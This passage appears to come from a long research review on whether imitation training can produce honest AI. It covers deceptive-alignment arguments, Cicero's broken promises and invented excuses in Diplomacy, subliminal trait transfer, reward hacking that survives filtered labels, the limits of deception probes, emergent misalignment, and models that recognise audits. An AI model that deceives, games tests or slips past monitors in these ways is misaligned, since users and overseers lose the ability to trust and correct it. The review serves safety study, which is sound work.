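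Copies of one person also share her blind spots. Suppose a misleading argument has a 1% chance of fooling each of ten advisers. If they err independently, it will fool six or more of them about twice in ten billion cases. If they are copies of one person with the same information, it may fool all ten 1% of the time.

Wentworth expected HCH to be much less safe and much less capable than people doing research normally. Hubinger thought HCH was probably safe but too weak. If weakness did not matter, the developers could easily make HCH harmless by telling everyone in it to answer only arithmetic questions. Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky would think finding a capable and aligned replacement for HCH is about as hard as the whole alignment problem.

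Hubinger's solution was to give a myopic agent a more powerful objective. One candidate was market making, in which the model acts as a trader or market maker and is scored by human approval. He suspected that a myopic agent in that setting would not deceive anyone but would exploit the approval signal in unsafe ways, which he considered a serious problem, though less bad than deception. However, an agent with such an objective no longer has an honest person to copy, so the original reason for expecting honesty no longer applies. dxu's question is therefore still open for the more powerful systems that Hubinger thought people would need.

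### How exact the copy must be

Harris concluded from Yudkowsky's warning about imperfect copies of Bob that by the time developers could copy Bob accurately enough, they would have built an AGI, and somebody else would have built one years earlier by an easier method. Yudkowsky accepted this as closer to his view.

Yudkowsky thinks an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be valuable because it would be trustworthy in the same way, which is not true of a reinforcement learner trained to win that person's approval. But he argues that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to play Go so much like the old master Shusaku that a scholar could not tell the difference than it is to beat him. An AI that could pass for a human in every respect would probably have to be smarter than any human, since it would need all the human abilities in addition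 to its own.

The kind of error in the imitation also matters. Yudkowsky would trust a copy of Christiano that differed only in being five IQ points duller, but he would not trust a copy merely because people could not tell it from the original, since it might do anything that people cannot detect. For example, people would not be able to distinguish the original from a copy that tells the truth whenever someone can check and lies when nobody can.

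Christiano considers perfect imitation implausible, so he would have a smarter AI oversee the weaker one and examine its thinking for signs that an action has a harmful hidden purpose. This amounts to another filter, applied to the imitator rather than the target.

Another response to imperfect copying is to make the imitator ask for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the remaining probability to consult the person it copies. Suppose two accounts of Bob fit his records. One gives him a 95% chance of admitting a fault and a 5% chance of hiding it, while the other gives 60% and 40%. An imitator that takes the lower figure for each action will admit the fault 60% of the time, hide it 5% of the time, and ask Bob the other 35%.

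The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the person acting throughout, its probability with the imitator acting instead has an upper limit. This holds even though the imitator starts out knowing nothing and its questions quickly become rarer. The theorem shows precisely how a copy can be nearly as safe as the original, but it does not protect against the salesman's lies, because they are not unlikely. Such an imitator also could not consult HCH itself, which is too large to run.

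### The simple planner that fits the records

David Krueger, who led the study of hidden incentives in content recommenders, argued in 2019 that imitation might produce a dangerous planner instead of a copy of the person. People make decisions by planning, so a good imitator should learn a similar process, but probably not exactly the same one. For example, a person might plan only so far ahead, and the imitator might learn to plan without that limit. Krueger was quite unsure how much this mattered.

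A learner that weighs simplicity against accuracy might choose "achieve the goal" over "pursue the goal as this person would", because the first rule may be simpler. Suppose it takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe but predicts each record worse by an average of 0.1 bits. The two rules are then tied after 10,000 records, and after a million the simpler one is 99,000 bits behind, so the learner will reject it. But if both rules predict the same behaviour in every recorded situation, the learner will prefer the simpler one however many records there are.

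Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, deny that the records could be so uninformative. If pursuing a goal perfectly means taking over the world to be sure of success, no human has ever behaved that way. Even someone who spends hours agonising over a paper's wording is easy to distinguish from such a planner. They add that a learner has to explain all of its data, and that it would be oddly complicated to conclude that people act like people in most situations and like perfect planners in a few.

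This seems a good answer to the extreme case, at least for a learner as capable as they assume. It is weaker for small departures from the target. If others could check nearly all of an honest woman's recorded statements, "she tells the truth" and "she avoids lies that people would discover" would fit the records about equally well, and an imitator might learn either.

### Six arguments that imitation would be catastrophic

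Krueger's argument is one of six that Cohen and Hutter try to rebut. Two of the others come from Yudkowsky, and one each from Christiano, the writer Gwern Branwen, and Hubinger and his co-authors. Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct, and Branwen does not think his scenario likely.

| Argument | How the imitator goes wrong | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention director** | Whatever decides what the imitator should think about seizes resources to improve its predictions | It has only ever affected a computation, so it has no reason to believe it can affect anything else |
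| **Cartesian demon** | The imitator suspects that intelligent beings are producing its data, and copies a harmful "mistake" that they time carefully | A simpler explanation accounts for the same data without the beings |
| **Simplicity of optimality** | It learns to pursue goals perfectly and not as people do | People's behaviour is easy to tell from perfect planning |
| **Character destiny** | It believes it is in a story about an AI that takes over the world | A human author could not write a plan that would really work |
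| **Rational subroutine** | Its ability to simulate human planning takes over | A simulated plan is only a prediction until something carries it out |
| **Deceptive alignment** | A hidden planner imitates people until training ends | Training would wear the planner away |

Cohen and Hutter also argue that an advanced imitator should imitate humans well, and that an AI that gained total control over humanity and then accepted its extinction would be a very poor imitation. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept humanity's extinction if they did.

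For an imitator to be deceptively aligned, a planner inside it would have to believe that it is part of a program running on a computer, that its answers during training affect how its parameters change, and that its answers after training will affect the world.

Cohen and Hutter first object that the planner does not need these beliefs. Its past choices have only ever affected the computation that produced a prediction, so the simplest account of its situation ends when that computation ends. The planner may know a great deal about the Earth, because it has to predict people who live there, but an account in which its own choices change the Earth needs an additional part that nothing in its experience requires. With the simpler account, the planner would have no reason to sacrifice anything for an opportunity after training.

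Their second objection is that the planner could not protect itself from being changed by training. The network must contain some part that works out what a person would do, and during training the planner's only useful job is to let that part's answer through. They remark that a rock could do this, so training should replace the planner with a fixed "yes" or use its parameters for something that improves prediction. The planner cannot prevent this by behaving well, because training usually adjusts the parameters somewhat even when the answer is correct.

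The planner and the imitating part might share parameters. For this case, Cohen and Hutter imagine a network that identifies both the subject of a picture and the artist on a recording. If its developers stop training it on recordings but continue with pictures, it will gradually lose its ability to recognise artists. They expect that a planner's ability to decide whether to imitate will likewise decline if it goes unused. They do not call this argument conclusive, because it depends on how developers build the network. They also point out that the examples of deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization* involve reinforcement learners, not imitators.

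The second objection assumes that the planner does nothing useful during training. Hubinger's imitator would use powerful planning to work out what HCH would say, so training would tend to preserve it. If that planner had a goal of its own, we would have to rely mostly on the first objection. But an imitator that has read about how companies train and release AI systems has some evidence about its own position, even if it has never seen its answers affect anything. Cohen and Hutter would answer that this knowledge still does not show which effects the planner's own choices would have. How easily a capable model could fill that gap is partly an empirical question.

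### No more honest than the people it copies

Cohen and Hutter's case is about extinction, and much of it depends on what people cannot do, such as take over the world. That part doesn't apply to deception. Almost everyone can tell a lie, so an imitator that lies to a customer may be imitating humans very well.

The same difference limits two of their other rebuttals. A human author cannot write a working plan for world domination, but she can easily write a convincing lie for an AI in her story. And when an imitator simulates the salesman planning to hide the damp, the simulated plan has an effect outside the computer, because it produces the sentence he would say next, and the imitator says that sentence to a real buyer.

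Systems that people use also tend not to be pure imitators. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the leading language models as reinforcement learners that are penalized for departing from a purely predictive base model. If the base model imitates someone honest, such a system incurs a larger penalty for lying, but it may still lie. Suppose the base model gives a certain lie a probability of one in a thousand, and telling it earns the system a reward equal to 10 nats of penalty. Maximizing reward minus penalty multiplies the odds of lying by e^10, or about 22,000, so the system will lie about 96% of the time.

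If the base model gave the lie a probability of exactly zero, no finite reward could make the planner tell it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* therefore proposes using the cautious imitator from 2021 as the base. If the people it copied never attempted some act, the penalty could stop even a superhuman planner from attempting it. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. The paper also proves that ordinary predictors give too little protection, but the proof applies to an idealised predictor, not a real network.

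Hubinger's answer to dxu is therefore correct but incomplete. A person can be honest and plan well, and developers could copy such a person without first defining honesty. They would instead have to choose a suitable target and copy it accurately, which may be much easier for modest tasks. But for the tasks Hubinger and Yudkowsky had in mind, the target has to be more capable than any person whose honesty developers could check. HCH is the main candidate, but Hubinger expected it to be too weak.

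## Removing deception from the examples an imitator learns from

Developers who can't find an honest target can try editing the records of a dishonest one. Imitation training pulls a model towards the rate of lying in its records, as the salesman's log loss showed. If he lied in 30 of 100 situations and an editor deleted 27 of those records, his imitator would minimise its log loss by lying about 4% of the time (3 of the remaining 73). The editor still has to recognise the lies, but this is easier than screening a planner's proposals because old records don't change in response to her filter.

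### A negotiator trained on other people's lies

A well-known attempt dates from November 2022. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Meta's system Cicero, which negotiated in English with people who often lied to each other.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then all submit their moves at the same time. Players can rarely advance without help, but promises aren't binding. Meta's team had records of 40,408 online games with dialogue, containing almost 13 million messages. A model trained only to imitate those messages would have learned both to negotiate and to lie.

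The team therefore used a language model to write the messages and a separate planner to choose the moves. An "intent", meaning a set of moves for the sender and the recipient, connected the two. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain how the same team attached intents to the old messages:

1. For each turn, a model estimated how likely it was that a player would open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.
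2. On the remaining turns, they trained a second model to predict a player's moves from the conversation. Since most of these players had done what they said, it tended to predict what an honest speaker would do.
3. They used this second model to label every message in the full collection with the moves it implied. Before each prediction they inserted a line from each side confirming the orders, so that the model would treat the matter as agreed.
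4. They trained the language model to write each message given its label. During a game, the planner supplied the label, which contained the move that Cicero intended at that moment.

The first step deleted data only for the model that produced the labels. The lies stayed in the language model's training data, but they were labeled as if they were true. Suppose a player wrote "I'll support you into Holland" and then attacked Holland. The label would show him supporting the move, so the language model would learn from his message how people talk when they mean to help. This kept his negotiating skill in the training data but removed the connection between his message and his attack. On a small test set, the labels matched what the messages said 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

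The victims' complaints identified the deception, so nobody had to define it. This worked partly because Diplomacy reveals everyone's moves at the end of the turn. Complaints would miss deception that the victim never discovers, as when a buyer never finds out about the damp wall.

### What the planner and the filters rewarded

The planner predicted the other players' moves, then chose the move with the highest value of

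expected score + 0.003 × ln(probability of the move),

where the probability came from a model that imitated human players and had read the conversation. The second term favours keeping agreements, since people usually do, but only slightly. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability to keeping an agreement and 1% to attacking the partner. Keeping it then earns a bonus of 0.003 × ln 90, or about 0.0135. If expected score is the share of the game's points, as in one of the message filters, Cicero will attack whenever this gains it more than about 1.4 percentage points. An average player's share is 14.3%.

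Sixteen classifiers then screened the messages for nonsense and together rejected 53% of candidates in tournament games. Another filter rejected a message if it made Cicero's planned move seem less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages, this filter caught 13 of the 20 that contradicted the plan.

A third filter made Cicero less candid. When the choice of message mattered enough, it estimated how each of eight candidates would change the recipient's moves and discarded the three that were worst for Cicero. Brown and colleagues wanted to stop Cicero from announcing an attack to its victim, and compared this to not revealing that you will play Rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors. But the filter selected messages by their effect on the reader, like the woman in HCH who keeps the most persuasive draft. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists withholding information about its plans among the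 ways Cicero deceived supposed allies. Whether such silence counts as deception depends on the definition, as with the negotiator's reserve price.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose players did not know they were facing an AI. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that the planner's control over the dialogue had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

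### Promises that matched the plan of the moment

Peter Park and colleagues dispute this in a 2024 survey, also called *AI Deception*. They found broken agreements and lies in transcripts of Cicero's games. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England was convinced.

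Critics have proposed a way that Cicero could have broken agreements without sending a false message. It recalculated its intended moves every time it sent or received a message, and played the latest ones at the end of the turn. A promise could therefore match the plan when Cicero sent it, but the planner could drop that plan two minutes later, and nothing required Cicero to tell the ally. A filter that compares each message with the current plan would pass every message in such an exchange, even if the broken promise led the ally to lose a province.

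Park and colleagues make a good argument that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had agreed on the attack before it reassured England. But the system's design allows another explanation. The planner chose moves only for the current turn, while the intents for later turns came from a model that imitated people and predicted each pair's moves from that pair's own conversation. A promise to defend England later could have matched a forecast based on a friendly exchange with England, even though the exchange with Germany suggested an attack. Cicero would then have misled England, and harmed it just as much, without ever planning to mislead it.

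A third case has a simpler cause. After Cicero broke down for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Intents described only moves on the board, so on any other subject Cicero was still imitating the people in its records, and nothing tied its messages to the truth. Those people often discussed their personal lives, so the language model invented details about one. The team knew this and blocked about a hundred words and phrases to reduce it.

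### How often it happened

Selected transcripts can't show how common such cases were. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games with 69 human participants, who knew that at least one opponent was a machine. The players recorded their intended moves before negotiating and marked the messages they thought were lies. A program compared the moves each side said it would make with the moves it made.

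| | Cicero to humans | Humans to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that the program flagged as broken commitments | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages that the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

Cicero broke its word about half as often as people did, although people suspected it twice as often. The program used to detect broken commitments was inaccurate, since only 51% of its flags were correct and it missed 29% of the broken commitments in a test sample. The comparison is still informative if the program made similar errors for Cicero and people. The program counted an unannounced change of plan as a broken commitment, so it covers the mechanism that the critics describe, but it could not detect a false offer of a general alliance.

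Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but conversation seems to have contributed little to those wins. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero in which three copies could send messages and four could not. The most useful form of communication gained a copy 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8 centres.

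These results count against a strict version of dxu's second premise, because Cicero lied less than the people it imitated and planned better than they did. But it learned to judge positions mostly by playing against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human play, so its planning did not come from those people. It did about half as well as people at persuasion, the skill that depends most on other people's beliefs. Nobody tested a version without the honest labels, so we can't say whether honesty caused this weakness.

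Cicero's short horizon also makes it hard to interpret. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, it did not consider how a conversation might affect its relationships later in the game. It therefore had no reason to spend several turns winning an ally's trust in order to betray him, or to protect its reputation. They suggested that a system that considered relationships might use dialogue more strategically. I expect such a system would be better at both keeping and exploiting alliances, and the per-message filter would do little to prevent the exploitation.

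### Traits that pass through screened data

Cicero's developers at least knew that a lie would appear as a mismatch between a message and a move. But Cloud and colleagues reported in July 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data in which nobody can see it, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published their study in April 2026.

*Mechanist* (2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and have it generate unrelated material such as number sequences. They discard any output that is badly formatted or might relate to the trait. Then they train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same original model, on the rest. Although this training data contains only numbers, the student now names cats as its favourite animal more often.

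The effect also occurred with a harmful trait. According to Nature Asia's (2026) summary of the study, when the teacher was misaligned, the student gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose the teacher and student start as the same model, with two parameters, u and v, both at zero. The model's answer to a number prompt is u + v, and its fondness for cats is u + 2v. Training the teacher to like cats moves it to u = 0.1 and v = 0.2, which raises its fondness to 0.5. This also changes its answer to the number prompt from 0 to 0.3, because both depend on the same parameters. A student trained only to answer 0.3 will raise u and v equally, to 0.15 each. Its fondness for cats is then 0.45, nearly as high as the teacher's.

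Suppose a student has a different design, in which fondness for cats is u − v. It learns the same answer in the same way, but its fondness for cats ends up at zero. Training on the numbers passes on the trait only if the student's parameters connect numbers and cats as the teacher's do.

Real models mostly behave the same way. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, though recent work has found transfer between different models when the prompts cover many subjects. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own outputs, which were scored by a judge with a hidden preference. The preference reached the student through the scores alone, but the researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on another model.

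Other groups have reproduced the basic effect on small open models, so it does not depend on one company's systems. Its importance for ordinary training is less certain:

- *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a finding that the trait can disappear if the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, differs between training and testing.
- *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap form of training that adjusts a small set of added parameters. If this is right, training all of a model's parameters might not produce it.
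- Most of the traits are very simple. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues call this a limitation and want further research on complex ones.

A disposition to deceive is more complex than a preference for an animal. A student may also pick up a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student sometimes shifted more towards a related colour than towards the teacher's favourite.

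Subliminal learning shows that a filter that reads the content of examples can miss information in their statistics. This hardly matters for an imitator of the salesman, because he is not a copy of the model that learns from him. It matters more for training towards HCH, where the human's answers partly come from an earlier version of the model. If that version had acquired a hidden goal, the human might remove every misleading answer and still pass the goal on. Subliminal learning doesn't support dxu's claim that deception and planning come from the same reasoning, because continuing a sequence of numbers doesn't require liking cats.

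*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proposes that the teacher's instruction slightly biases its choice of numbers, and that this bias accumulates in the student as a drift in one direction. As a defence, the paper uses that direction to control the drift during training, and tests this on a tendency to give malicious responses as well as on favourite animals. However, many defences require developers to know which trait they are looking for. They would know to look for deception, but perhaps not for the particular goal that a model was hiding.

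### Good answers with bad reasoning

A filter can also pass an example with bad reasoning if its result is fine. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 post on the LessWrong forum by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, reports an experiment on reward hacking. The post was not peer-reviewed.

Researchers gave a model programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. An honest program fails that test, while a hack detects the test and returns the wrong answer needed to pass it. The researchers had the model answer under an instruction that encouraged hacking, discarded the answers that hacked, and trained the model on the remaining honest programs without the instruction. After this training, the model hacked more often, even on problems of the same kind.

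A faulty filter seems an unlikely explanation. One cleaned set contained only 146 examples, so the lead author could check many of them by hand. She found two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed and removed them.

The examples still included the model's written reasoning. According to the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified one of the tests as wrong. The model may have learned to think about the tests, which can lead to a hack later even if it did not in the example.

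This shows that the filter was crude, since it checked only the programs, not the reasoning. A stricter filter could also remove the suspicious reasoning. But many of the texts looked innocent, and the experiment has the same structure as subliminal learning, because the same model produced the data under an instruction and then learned from it without one. Removing every mention of tests might therefore not remove the whole effect. The stricter filter would also remove some useful reasoning, since an honest programmer needs to notice when a test is wrong.

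Azarbal later worked on a method that uses the effect in reverse. Developers have the model answer under an instruction that discourages misbehaviour, then train it on those answers under a more tolerant instruction, so it learns to behave well even when the instruction would allow misbehaviour. A related method, inoculation prompting, keeps the bad examples but adds an instruction that asks for the bad trait. Training on the examples this way makes the model less likely to show the trait unprompted than training without the instruction would.

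Cicero's labels worked on a similar principle. In each case, the developers change the context that accompanies an example instead of deleting the example, so they lose less of the skill it contains. This approach still depends on the new context being right. If a salesman's lie carries the label "the wall is dry", the imitator can learn from it to say the wall is dry only when that is true. Someone has to make sure that the imitator later receives the truth about the wall and has no other reason to lie.

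### Changing what a model reads first

Developers could also filter the general text a language model learns from before any specialised training. One reason is to avoid Gwern Branwen's scenario, in which an imitator identifies itself as a character in a story about a treacherous AI. With fewer such stories in its data, it would have less basis for predicting that an AI will act treacherously.

Developers can delete documents in which an AI deceives its makers or add documents in which it is honest. Suppose a collection contains a million of each. A model that simply follows these proportions will expect deception half the time. Deleting 90% of the deceptive documents reduces this to one in eleven, and so does adding nine million honest ones. To delete documents, developers need a detector. If the whole collection has a billion documents and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones,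 they will also lose about ten million harmless documents. Adding documents needs no detector, but somebody has to write them, and they have to be varied enough to affect how the model behaves outside stories.

Neither change makes the model unable to deceive. When the context is informative, a model follows it rather than the overall proportions in its training data, so if a conversation starts to resemble one of the remaining stories of treachery, the model may well continue that story. It can also learn about deception from novels, court reports and advertisements that never mention an AI.

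Removing descriptions of deception as well would do more damage. A model that had never read about a lie would be bad at predicting people and easy to fool. Its developers would also find it harder to build a filter that relies on the model's own concept of deception, because they would have deleted the examples from which it could learn that concept.

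## Finding and training out deception in present models

A language model trained on enough text about liars to imitate one may also contain an internal trace of its own lying. If that trace is simple, developers could monitor it or train against it without first defining deception. If dxu's argument is right, deception should be hard to pick out, and training that removes it should also damage planning. Researchers have tested the first prediction many times since 2025 but have barely tested the second.

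### Reading a lie from the inside

A language model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and reworks them layer by layer to predict what comes next. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes those numbers as its input. It gives each one a fixed weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability:

P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are values that the probe learns from examples, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one choice of w worked for every kind, the model would have a single internal direction for deception, and a filter could be very short.

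In February 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published probes meant to detect strategic deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a probe is trained. The model processes the same statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, after being told to pretend to be an honest person and again after being told to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the statement is identical, the probe can separate the two cases only by what the instruction changed inside the model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes scored above 0.96 on a measure called AUROC when tested on models that were concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety tests.

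AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. Even with an AUROC of 0.96, a developer has to set a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose the scores of honest and deceptive replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer accepts false alarms on 1% of honest replies.

| AUROC | Share of deceptive replies caught |
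|---|---|
| 0.999 | 98% |
| 0.96 | 56% |
| 0.80 | 13% |
| 0.69 | 5% |

If 100 replies in 100,000 are deceptive, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 would catch 56 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The early probes sometimes raised false alarms on completely honest replies, and in later tests they often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive.

### One kind of lie at a time

Natarajan and colleagues tested probes of this type on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies from Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. With the original pair of instructions, the average AUROC was only 0.689. On one set, in which the model is under pressure to deny a fact it has learned, the AUROC was 0.374, meaning that the probe usually gave honest replies higher deception scores than lies.

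The researchers then wrote new pairs of instructions, many of them aimed at a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or telling part of the truth. The best single probe raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best kind-specific probe for each set raised it to 0.797, but that figure is an upper bound because they chose the probes after seeing the results. Probes trained on examples from the same set as the test scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations evidently contained the information needed to detect deception, but it was hard to find using examples of other kinds of lies.

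*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found the same pattern in four sizes of a newer model, Gemma 3. These are the AUROC scores for the largest, with 27 billion parameters.

| Probe trained on | Tested on false answers to factual questions | Tested on role-played deception | Tested on statements that contradict the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers to factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
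| Role-played deception | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Statements that contradict the model's beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The probe that scored 0.15 would have scored 0.85 with its outputs reversed, so it had detected something connected with lying in the new setting. But nobody could know to reverse them without labelled examples from that setting.

Kumar also noticed that the model told the truth in 29–41% of the factual answers where it had been instructed to deceive. The probe scored these answers just as deceptive as the real lies. It may have detected an intention to deceive, or only that the instructions mentioned deceiving. Nobody instructs the salesman's imitator to lie about the wall, so a probe that only detects such instructions could miss that lie.

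Probes perform much better when only the style or topic changes. The performance of Kumar's probes dropped sharply when the model answered in the style of a pirate or a poet, but training on four such styles restored an average AUROC of about 0.98 on four others. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between lies about geography, science and history in a small model, but the lies all followed one template, and the paper acknowledges that its probe may have learned the template.

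*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results, suggesting that a model has many internal directions for truth, some general and some specific to one subject. In Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. But a probe trained on every kind together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists.

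This is better news for a filter than dxu might have expected, and it fits the hope that deception is a natural abstraction. But the examples used to find the general direction included the difficult kinds of lie. Ying and colleagues' success with those kinds therefore doesn't show that the probe would catch a kind nobody had thought to include, which is the kind the planner with four reports would move to.

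A direction that can be used to detect lies may also be useless for preventing them. Researchers can steer a model by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. When Ying and colleagues steered with directions specific to one subject, the model became more confident in correct answers, but steering with the general direction made its answers slightly worse. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise reports that being able to detect deception does not imply being able to control it.

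### Asking the model what it knows

Some researchers think this work is premature because you cannot search a network for strategic deception until you know what in the network would count as a belief or an intention. Each belief or intention may not have a simple counterpart inside the model. An intention might be a property of the whole network, just as a chess program's ability to pick good moves is not contained in any single part of the program.

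Others reply that developers can make progress with a less ambitious detector, one that finds what the model believes about a fact and flags any statement that contradicts it. This would catch every intentional lie, whatever its purpose, so developers would not need to determine whether a lie was strategic. The reply works best for facts such as which country Paris is in. It is much less clear that a model stores "this safeguard is adequate" in a form anyone could find. A model might also say whatever pleases the listener without representing it as true or false, which would leave the detector no belief to compare with the statement. The detector would also miss the misleading report that contains only true sentences.

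*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer-service agents without looking inside the model, using 112 cases about refunds, deposits, insurance claims and similar matters. In one, a shop owes a customer a refund to her card. The researchers first ask the model, with no customer present, whether she is entitled to it. They let the model deal with her only if it answers correctly, and they give it a private incentive to keep the money in the company. They never tell it to lie. If it then invents a policy about opened packages, it can't be because it didn't know she was entitled to the refund.

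The paper tested 18 models in this way. Some rarely made false claims under the incentive alone, while others did so in several lines of business, and most lied far more when explicitly instructed to. This variation counts against the simple rule that any model able to handle such a negotiation will lie in it. Because each case has a written policy behind it, researchers can establish beforehand what the model knows, whereas the buyer of a damp house would need someone to inspect the wall.

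### Bad advice that spreads

If a model's different kinds of bad conduct share an internal cause, developers might not have to find them one by one. Evidence for a shared cause comes from emergent misalignment, an unintended effect of training that Betley and colleagues reported and named in February 2025. After they trained a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the model seemed to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code.

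Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the cause in a 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen before it had received any bad training. He had the model read the same answer after two different introductions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. Across four unrelated topics, these differences lay largely along the same few directions.

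Nadaf then trained the model on bad data while deleting those directions from its activations at every step. The model gave broadly misaligned answers 0% of the time, compared with 27.7% without the deletion, and deleting randomly chosen directions made no difference. Adding the original directions to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. So this model already had a compact representation of something like a reckless character, and training on bad data used it.

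However, the deletion also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. This fits the pattern dxu predicted for deception and planning, but the support is weak because the narrow behaviour was itself misconduct and not a useful skill. Editing the model's parameters after the bad training did not remove the tendency. Nadaf worked alone and on a single model. In his comparison, the educational version of the code led to at least as many misaligned answers as the insecure version, contrary to the original finding.

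Other work suggests that the shared part exists but is modest. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared models trained on bad code, medical, financial and sports advice, and found one substantial common component alongside several largely separate ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that bad training strengthened internal features linked to manipulation, sarcasm and role-play in every model it examined, and weakened those linked to refusal and empathy. Suppressing the common component would probably reduce several kinds of misconduct without eliminating any of them.

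The spreading also makes small errors in a data filter more serious. According to *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), replacing just 1% of ordinary training data with misaligned examples reduced a model's honesty by more than 20%. A Qwen model kept its scores in mathematics and programming, and its score on a broad knowledge test rose from 64.5 to 69.7 with 5% misaligned data. A model can therefore become much less honest without losing these abilities, but dxu's claim is about removing deception, which is harder than adding it.

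### Training models to lie less

The most thorough recent attempt to train deception out of a model used AI systems as the researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the task to agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, which the study defined as stating under pressure something the model privately knows to be false. They tried to correct these failures in a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters.

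Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the model and received a score. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions. For each of several tests, the score measured what share of the distance to perfect behaviour the method had covered:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

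The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method covered 60% of the distance on two tests and none on a third, an ordinary average would give it 40%, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by fixing one kind of lie and neglecting the others.

The best method reduced deception on the tests the agents were working towards and on a separate test they never saw. It also worked in longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke a lie, and on a model 4.5 times larger. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose an unseen test that involved the same mechanism, lying under pressure. They consider lying on instruction a different mechanism, which a method might not affect. The result is consistent with the probe findings, since the training carried over to new situations but wasn't tested on new kinds of deception.

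In a test on a larger system, another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce all ten failures together. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The winning dataset contained only about 2,400 examples.

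A model can also improve its audit score by learning to recognise an audit, as Ofria's simulated organisms learned to recognise his test environment. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that made the larger models more aware that they were being evaluated. This removes an obvious way for the training to go wrong, but only if researchers can tell when a model has noticed the evaluation. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. If Soares is right about how general skills combine into deception, success with a 2-billion-parameter model is little evidence of success with a much more capable one.

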